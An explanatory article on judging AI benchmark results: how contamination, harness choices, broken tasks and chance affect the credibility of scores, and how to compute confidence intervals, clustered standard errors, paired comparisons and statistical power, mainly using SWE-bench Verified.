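# How high a benchmark score is and how credible it is: measuring, comparing and reporting AI benchmark results

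## The two questions to ask of a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to measure what their models can do, researchers to track progress, and buyers and regulators to choose between models or judge their risks. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) adds the condition that researchers must adopt the dataset and its metric "as a shared framework for the comparison of methods". The result is usually a single percentage, which is easy to compare with another but does not show how far to trust it.

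A task is one question or problem in a benchmark, though terms vary. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, calls a task a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### From one task to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of programming ability, has 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It never sees the tests that will grade its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these tests. The first group failed before the human programmers made their fix and passed afterwards, so it checks that the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks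 that the model has broken nothing else. The model passes a task only if both groups pass. The score is the percentage of tasks passed, so a model that passes 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70%.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or run a command. The harness is that software together with the prompts, tools and limits of the run (many writers call it a "scaffold"). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs, shows how many choices go into a harness. In its prompt, Epoch describes the problem and tells the model not to modify the tests. The model gets tools for running commands and editing files, and a limit on how much text it may read and write. It works in a sealed environment with no network access. Epoch has deleted all project history after the problem report from that environment, because the history contains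 the human solution. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

These choices affect the score, sometimes greatly. When Epoch overhauled its harness, environments and limits in February 2026, performance improved significantly. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the harness. So a score reflects both the model and the harness. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score, often obscure this. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) count at least five things that jointly produce a score: the model, the harness, the effort spent getting the best out of the model, the kind of tasks sampled, and whether the model had already seen them. They complain that leaderboards publish only the model and the score.

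### Two models a point apart

In an invented example, two models attempt a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Model A passes 355 tasks and scores 71%, while Model B passes 350 and scores 70%. Model A's score is higher by five tasks.

Model A's developer ran the benchmark once, in a harness it had tuned on the same 500 tasks, and trained the model on web pages collected after the solutions went online. An outside evaluator ran Model B five times, in a harness chosen beforehand, and Model B's training data ends before anyone had written the tasks. For a company that wants a model to repair faults in its own private code, Model B's 70% is better evidence than Model A's 71%.

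The company has weaker evidence about Model A's programming ability, but Model A may still be as good as its score, or better. The company therefore cannot conclude that Model B is the better programmer.

### The proposal, and what it defines

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose that evaluators ask "how high is the score" and, separately, "how credible is the score as evidence of genuine capability", rather than only which model scores higher.

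Song and colleagues base their proposal on a contrast between two abilities. Exam-oriented competence is the ability to produce correct answers under fixed formats and marking rules. Principled capability is what remains on tasks the model has never met, once contamination is excluded as far as possible. Contamination means that the model was exposed, in training or during the test, to the benchmark's tasks or answers. Angulo and colleagues illustrate the same worry with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with earlier access to the answer key. Song and colleagues still see practical value in exam-oriented competence, since many real deployments also use standard prompts and constrained answer formats, but they object to reading it as proof of principled capability.

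They then make the idea formal. Let s_B be the score a model would get on average over all questions of the benchmark's kind, and s_0 the score it would get on an idealised equivalent free of contamination. Then:

Δ = s_B − s_0

confidence = φ(|Δ|), where φ is some function that falls as |Δ| grows

Suppose Model A would score 71% on the benchmark's kind of question and 62% on the clean equivalent, while Model B would score 70% and 69%. The gap Δ is 9 points for Model A and 1 point for Model B, so Model B's score is more credible, although it is lower. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so a score that understates the model's ability is also less credible. Song and colleagues leave the shape of φ open, so the definition can rank scores by credibility but cannot quantify it.

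The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe Δ, because the clean equivalent is an idealisation. Training data are too vast to search exhaustively, and even after a developer removes the exact questions, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and machine-written variants may remain. An evaluator also can't tell from a correct answer how the model arrived at it. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping team, models each correct answer as a mixture of memory and generalisation in unknown proportions. An evaluator can write fresh tasks as a stand-in for the clean equivalent, but if these are harder than the originals, scores will differ even without contamination. Song and colleagues look for indirect signs of contamination by checking whether garbled versions of the questions raise a model's score.

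A report needs to address credibility separately because nobody can measure Δ. If someone could, they would subtract it from s_B and publish s_0, and the report would hardly need a second dimension.

The definition is a reasonable account of contamination but too narrow for credibility in general. Both s_B and s_0 are long-run averages, whereas a leaderboard shows the result on a few hundred particular tasks, so Δ doesn't account for luck. Neither formula has a term for the prompt or the harness. *CreditAudit* deals with that separately, through the spread of a model's scores over reworded instructions. Both formulas also count an answer as right when it matches the answer key. If the key is wrong equally often in both sets of tasks, the errors largely cancel in the subtraction, Δ stays near zero, and a badly marked test still gets high confidence.

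A wider definition avoids this by treating credibility as how well a score supports a stated claim about what the model can do. The claim must be stated because the same score can support one claim and not another. A carefully run 70% on SWE-bench Verified is good evidence that the model can resolve about 70% of those problems in that harness. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do a software engineer's job or write code in a language other than Python.

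### Four sources of doubt

A benchmark score can fail to support a claim for at least four reasons. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), reviewing earlier research, mentions three of them: contamination, sensitivity to prompts and implementation details, and flawed datasets. Chance can also affect the score.

**Chance** affects a score in two ways. A model may answer the same task differently on different runs, which is prediction noise, and the benchmark's makers could have picked other tasks, which is data noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones, so data noise matters to anyone who wants to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (expected performance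 on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (expected performance on the wider population of similar ones). Evaluators often report one figure without saying which they mean. Chance also has a sizeable effect on rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) puts 13 models into a single leading group because sixth place is a plausible rank for each of them. Yet of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

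**Sensitivity to irrelevant details** is a change in the score caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of an instruction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a finding that small changes in the order of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Some differences between harnesses are arbitrary too, but others, such as better tools, let the model accomplish more.

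**Faults in the test** can be in single tasks. A task is broken if its wording or grading rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. One task in the original SWE-bench asked for a fix to a setting that the software ignored, but the hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. A sensible fix would therefore fail. Human checkers screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, yet Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in that version contain errors. A test can also be faulty as a whole even if every task in it is sound. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never ask for a haiku. It also reports that a search finds far fewer tasks for programming in Go than in Python, so a claim about "programming" may really be a claim about Python.

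**Contamination** led OpenAI to withdraw its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test, which is why Epoch cuts the network connection.

### Reliability and validity

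Researchers who design psychological and educational tests have long sorted such problems into those of reliability and those of validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give about the same result. Validity concerns what the result means. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. They break a benchmark into four parts, and validity can fail wherever one part connects to the next. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the claim is whatever the authors conclude about reasoning.

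Chance and sensitivity threaten a score's reliability, while faults in the test and contamination threaten its validity. Sensitivity does not quite fit under reliability, because a team that always uses the same prompt may get the same score every time and not notice a problem until another team tries a different prompt.

A test can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of its subject, as the poetry test without haiku would. But low reliability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard result from test theory: if a questionnaire's reliability is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, because noise in the measure obscures the relationship. Reliability is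 worth checking early for this reason and because it costs less to check. An evaluator can estimate it by running the test again under varied conditions, whereas validity calls for outside evidence. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR paid four maintainers of the projects concerned to review code changes that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of them, which repeat runs of the benchmark could not have shown.

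### What more tasks can and cannot fix

The usual response to a doubtful score is a bigger test. Whether that helps depends on the source of the doubt, and a simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of a score shows why:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / N + (variance between prompts) / V

N is the number of tasks and V the number of prompts or harnesses over which the evaluator averages. Adding tasks raises N but does not change the second term. For example, a score near 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks. If the choice of prompt contributes another 2 points, the total is about 2.8 points (the square root of 4 + 4). Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the part due to tasks to 1 point, but reduces the total only to about 2.2. With one prompt, the total would never fall below 2 points,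 however many tasks were added.

If an evaluator ignores the second term, a larger test makes the calculated confidence interval less reliable. The interval is meant to cover the true value 95% of the time, but it keeps narrowing as tasks are added while the real error does not. In Messing's simulations, such intervals covered the true value less and less often as the number of tasks grew.

The main source of variance differs from benchmark to benchmark. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance and all the prompt terms together only 2.7%, so adding questions is the right remedy there. On AILuminate, a safety test in which other AI models judge the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

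AI judges can also limit reliability, because a judge may favour particular models, and marking more tasks does not remove that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with judges that graded each answer from 0 to 5. With a single judge drawn from six current models, reliability could not exceed 0.798, just under the conventional threshold of 0.8, however many tasks were used. Three other sets of tasks did clear the threshold, and the ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers side by side instead of grading each alone. The ceiling therefore depends on how the judging is set up, and better judging can raise it.

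Making a benchmark larger does not by itself reduce faults or contamination either. If 7% of its tasks are broken and its makers produce ten times as many by the same method, about 7% will still be broken. If a model has seen the website the tasks came from, adding more tasks from that website will not help. Carefully checked or newly written tasks would help, even if the benchmark stayed the same size.

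Removing defective tasks can sometimes improve a benchmark. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had programmers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, discarded 68.3% of them as unfair or otherwise defective, and kept 500. The score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Part of the rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. However, the error from chance is larger with 500 tasks than with 1,699.

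## Putting an interval on one score

A model that scores 79.2% on 500 tasks might have scored 77% on another 500 of the same kind, or 80% on a second run of the same tasks. A confidence interval quantifies that uncertainty. The evaluator first has to decide what the score should estimate, because the same results give intervals of different widths for different quantities.

### Benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy

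An interval can describe benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on exactly these tasks, or generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar tasks. NIST formally defined both terms in February 2026. Only prediction noise, the model's inconsistency from run to run, affects an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so a single run would measure it exactly if the model always gave the same answers. Data noise, the variation due to which tasks were sampled, also affects an estimate of generalized accuracy, so its interval is wider.

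The interval can be much wider when a score is used as an estimate for new problems rather than for the problems tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts. The 95% interval on that score is about 2 points either way for those 99 problems, but about 9 points either way for new problems of the same kind.

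Evaluators usually want generalized accuracy, since few people care about those particular 99 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives some exceptions where the specific questions matter, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a list of important open problems in mathematics.

A claim about generalized accuracy needs a defined population of tasks, and benchmark makers seldom draw their tasks at random from one. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write programming tasks, then selected the final 100 for being difficult for current leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on them. That score generalizes, at best, to other tasks that are hard in the same way, and does not estimate the share of ordinary programming requests the model could complete.

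### What a mixed model adds

NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares three ways of computing an interval on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest takes the average score and divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times and averaging the results narrows the interval for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model narrows it further, and the estimated scores stay about the same.

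A mixed model describes every result at once in terms of how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. A simple version looks like this:

log-odds that model m passes task i = ability of m − difficulty of i

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. All the models answer the same questions, so each model's results help estimate the difficulties for the others.

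The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. The mixed model also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between argument questions.

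The narrower interval depends on more assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a similar statistical model to 29,923 results from AI agents. It assumes that each task, AI model and harness shifts the chance of success by a random amount that averages zero, and that the different kinds of shift are independent of one another. These assumptions may not hold for a benchmark that mixes two very different kinds of task, and the interval could then be too narrow. NIST claims the gain in precision only for a well-specified statistical model, though fitting one also gives some ways to check the assumptions. An evaluator with results for only one or two AI models loses little by using the simple average.

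### The standard error of a score

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of the simple average is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this textbook formula for AI evaluations. He treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger unseen set, so the result applies to accuracy on that larger set.

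According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the two leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2%. The standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or about 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.6 points, either way, from 75.6% to 82.8%. If someone drew many sets of 500 tasks from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

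This margin of 3.6 points applies to a population of tasks with the same mix of software projects as the benchmark. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) instead gives each of the 12 projects equal weight. The coding agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8% of the tasks. Its reweighted score is 78.0%, but the interval runs from 69.4% to 84.6%, about twice as wide as before. One reason is that two projects have fewer than five tasks each, but each now counts for a twelfth of the score.

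When a benchmark gives partial credit, the evaluator should calculate the standard error as the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n, because the pass-or-fail formula gives too large an error. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models mistakenly uses the pass-or-fail formula for such scores. The formula still gives an upper limit. For Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% on 100 tasks with partial credit, the standard error cannot be much more than 4.7 points if the tasks are independent.

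### Tasks that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate the same question into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong. Five questions about one passage therefore provide less information than five about different passages, which the formula above does not account for.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which he took from the social sciences:

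clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over all these pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the tasks are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

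For groups of equal size there is a shortcut, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m tasks per group and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a reading test has 100 passages with 5 questions each, and the correlation within a passage is 0.5. The variance is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the standard error is multiplied by √3, or about 1.7. A score of 79.2% on those 500 questions would have a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 1.8, and an interval of about 6.2 points either way. The 500 questions give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

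The effect of clustering varies widely between benchmarks. In Miller's results for Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error on two reading tests, from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

On SWE-bench Verified, the natural groups are the software projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public entries and found that differences between projects made up only 3.4% of the variance for the median entry. But even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Scores on 40 tasks from anywhere in the benchmark had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points for 40 tasks from just two projects.

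The right grouping isn't always obvious. The 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* span 87 projects, which suggests little clustering, but only 17 engineers wrote the tasks. If tasks by the same engineer tend to be hard for the same reasons, the evaluator should group them by engineer.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Running a benchmark several times averages out the model's inconsistency, but the tasks stay the same. For independent tasks:

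variance of the score = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance / R) / N

R is the number of runs and N the number of tasks. More runs shrink only the run-to-run part.

For GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance between tasks at 0.188 and the run-to-run variance at 0.055. One run on the 99 problems therefore gives an interval for generalized accuracy of about ±9.7 points. Five runs narrow it to ±8.8, and infinitely many would narrow it only to ±8.5. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model in the study and by 23% at most. Repetition helps so little because a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

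Repetition helps more when there are many tasks that a model passes on some runs and fails on others. In Miller's hypothetical benchmark, where the chance of passing a task is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds. The temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are, also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low one, 0.3, so their limits may not apply to models that answer more variably.

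Even so, a few repeats are often worthwhile, because an attempt costs much less than a good new task. On these programming problems, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost about 3.5 times as much as one attempt. A valid interval for benchmark accuracy also requires an estimate of the run-to-run variance, which takes at least two runs. Further runs can narrow that interval without limit, and four times as many runs halve it.

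Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the inconsistency between runs. A model that gets one true-or-false question right 70% of the time and another 40% of the time will always get the first right and the second wrong at zero temperature. This removes the run-to-run variance but increases the variance between tasks. In Miller's own example the variance between tasks triples, and more runs cannot reduce it. The average score may change too. Repeated runs also do not reduce any error from using a single prompt or judge.

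### Few tasks, or scores near 0 or 100%

Going 1.96 standard errors either way works if the possible scores roughly follow a bell curve, but they don't when there are few tasks or the score is near either end of the scale. Suppose a model passes 29 of 30 tasks, or 96.7%. The standard error is 3.3 points, so the interval runs from 90.2% to an impossible 103.1%. If the model passes all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the model could still fail other tasks.

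The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true pass rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate and not from the observed score. With z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For a score of 29 out of 30, the interval is centred on 91.4% with a half-width of 8.0 points, so it runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%.

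A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same answer. The evaluator starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, which produces a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. For 29 out of 30 this is Beta(30, 2), and its middle 95% runs from 83.3% to 99.2%. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

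Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 tasks with known true accuracy. Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which recomputes the score on thousands of random resamples of the tasks, also did poorly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations with 15 to 100 tasks, and also recommends Wilson for a single pass-or-fail score and advises against the bootstrap.

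Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no minimum number of tasks for the usual interval to be safe, since that depends on the case. For 396 out of 500, the choice hardly matters, as Wilson gives 75.4% to 82.5% and the usual interval is 75.6% to 82.8%. The simplest policy is to use Wilson for every pass-or-fail score. Free software such as that described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) will compute it from a table of results. But Wilson, like the usual interval, treats tasks as independent, so it does not solve the problem of groups.

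### Common mistakes

**An unlabelled error bar** can mean several things. For one run of GPT-4.1 on the LeetCode problems, an author could correctly print "± 2.3" (the standard deviation between runs), "± 5.0" (the standard error for generalized accuracy) or "± 9.7" (the 95% interval for generalized accuracy). Without a label, a reader can't tell which is meant. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, labels its error bars as standard deviations across three runs that differ only in the random seed. Almost 90% of these standard deviations are below 1 point, but they average 3.1 points on one benchmark of 100 questions.

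**Run-to-run spread is only part of the uncertainty.** A small spread means a rerun would give nearly the same score, but a different set of questions might not. Suppose a model gives identical answers on every run and scores 70% on 100 questions. The spread is zero, but the choice of questions still gives the score a standard error of 4.6 points. Wang criticises published evaluations that report only the spread between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports the uncertainty from both tasks and runs.

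**Counting repeated attempts as separate tasks** makes a benchmark look bigger than it is. Treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent tasks gives GPT-4.1 an interval of ±4.3 points. That is about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the original 99. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, such intervals contained the true generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. A sound alternative is to average the results for each task first, then compute the interval from those averages. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, did this with 394 tasks, each run three times.

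**Treating related tasks as independent** can make an interval even less reliable. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they all came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true value just 51% of the time.

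Resampling whole templates, a bootstrap version of clustered standard errors, raised coverage to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten groups are too few to show how much groups differ. On SWE-bench Verified, when all the tasks came from one software project, the same method's intervals never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on other tasks or models, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage on GSM-Symbolic to between 93% and 98%. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

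## Deciding whether two close scores differ

Suppose Model A passes 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (79.2%) and Model B passes 386 (77.2%). The 95% interval runs from 75.6% to 82.8% for Model A and from 73.5% to 80.9% for Model B. The 2-point gap may be due to chance, but the large overlap between the intervals is poor evidence that it is.

### Why overlap is a poor test

The two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors, which is 7.2 points here. That is too strict even for two unrelated scores, because chance seldom pushes one score up and the other down by a large amount at the same time. For independent scores:

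SE of the gap = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If two scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 points, the gap between them has a standard error of 2.6 points and is statistically significant from 5.1 points. A gap of 6 points would therefore be significant even though the scores' confidence intervals overlap. Checking for overlap can miss a significant gap, but if the intervals do not overlap, the gap is significant.

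The formula for independent scores is usually too strict as well, because both models attempted the same tasks. If those 500 tasks happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. Anthropic explains in its summary of Miller's work that a paired comparison removes the variance in question difficulty.

### Comparing the models task by task

Let A be 1 if Model A passes a task and 0 if it fails, and define B in the same way for Model B. Write a and b for the distance of each result from that model's average. The variance of the difference is the average of (a − b)², which expands to a² + b² − 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are the two models' variances, and the average of ab is their covariance, so:

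Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. The more often their results match, the smaller the variance of the difference. Dividing that variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

With pass-or-fail scores, the calculation needs only the tasks on which the models disagree. If q(A) is the share of tasks that only Model A passes and q(B) the share that only Model B passes, then:

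Var(A − B) = q(A) + q(B) − (q(A) − q(B))²

The same two scores can come from very different sets of results:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 360 | 384 |
| Only Model A passes | 36 | 12 |
| Only Model B passes | 26 | 2 |
| Both models fail | 78 | 102 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1.1 to 5.1 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points |

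McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 26 would occur about 25% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only 1.3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, only the 12-to-2 split lets the evaluator conclude that Model A is better.

A reader who has only the two scores can't tell which case applies. Scores of 396 and 386 could involve anywhere from 10 to 218 disagreements, so the standard error could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.0 points.

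Pairs near the top of SWE-bench Verified look like the first case. *Coding Agents Have Converged* applied McNemar's test to the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top 30 and found no significant differences. The median gap was one task, while the median number of disagreements (tasks that only one agent in the pair solved) was 61. With that many disagreements, a gap has to exceed 3 points to be significant. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks but disagreed on 36. On the larger original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

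Removing the tasks that every leading model passes makes the gaps look bigger without adding evidence. When the same study rescored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that separate at least some of the top 20, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. It still found no significant difference between neighbouring models, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both models get the same result.

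### Why repeated runs help more in a comparison

Wang splits the variance of the difference between two models' scores into data noise and prediction noise, as for a single score. Here, data noise comes from how much one model's lead over the other varies from task to task.

Pairing reduces the data noise, because the same tasks are hard for similar models. It does not reduce the prediction noise, because the two models' random errors on a task are independent, so their variances add. Much of the noise that remains after pairing is therefore prediction noise, which repeated runs average out. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helps little for a single score, since most of the variance lies between tasks. Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, where most of that between-task variance cancels.

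To see how large each part is in practice, Wang computed the paired standard error for every pair of models with available task-level results, over 100,000 pairs on many benchmarks. This all-pairs method shows whether a benchmark has a typical noise level or whether it depends on the pair. On most benchmarks, pairs with similar scores had similar noise, which gives a rule of thumb:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

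The rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. Wang derives it by assuming that both models have the same chance of passing any given task, and that this chance is close to 0 or 100% for most tasks.

Other data are roughly consistent with this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. For Model A, the rule gives 1.8 points, while the 61 disagreements typical of leading SWE-bench Verified entries give 1.6.

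The rule can still fail for a particular pair. Wang found much less noise than the rule predicts for two SWE-bench entries that shared their answers and differed only in a fixed filter, which is how a split like 12 to 2 can arise. Wang found more noise than predicted on multiple-choice tests where the models score little better than guessing.

Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, shows how pairing and repetition work together. For models that pass about half the tasks:

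| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The difference was larger for closely related models. Wang's table for SWE-bench Verified uses versions of models saved during training. The gap between scores in that table has a standard error of 1.9 points, whereas data noise alone would give 0.22 points.

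In one comparison of two training methods applied to the same starting model, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, just short of significance. Averaging the results over five consecutive saved versions raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, support Miller's advice against lowering the temperature. Lowering it to 0.2 turned much of the prediction noise into data noise and left the total noise about the same.

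With enough runs, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Many runs would show that the second model is better, yet a user who took the majority answer from many attempts would get nearly every question right with either. An evaluator therefore also has to decide how large a difference matters. Wang's measurements cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and they do not correct for tasks that come in groups.

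### How large a gap a benchmark can detect

The power of a comparison is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of significance about half the time, so the power is only 50%. The conventional target of 80% requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Miller's formulas, simplified to one run on each of n tasks, are:

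detectable gap = 2.8 × √(Var(A − B)/n)

tasks needed = 2.8² × Var(A − B)/gap²

For models that score about 79%, the rule of thumb gives a variance of 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166. At that variance, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are enough to detect a gap of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 3,250 tasks, and a 1-point gap about 13,000. The top eight entries on the leaderboard are within 2.8 points of one another.

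An evaluator who considers a missed difference especially serious can aim for higher power. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that 90% power multiplies the detectable gap by 1.16, which would raise it to about 6 points here.

Repeated runs lower the smallest detectable gap by reducing the prediction part of the variance. In Miller's hypothetical test with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang's figures for closely related models imply that detecting a 2-point gap would take about 8 runs of each model, and a 1-point gap about 45. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a separate power analysis on the same benchmark that gave about 9 and 36 runs for the same gaps. Thirty-six runs take 18,000 attempts per model. A single run of the larger, 13,000-task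 benchmark takes fewer attempts but requires writing 12,500 new tasks.

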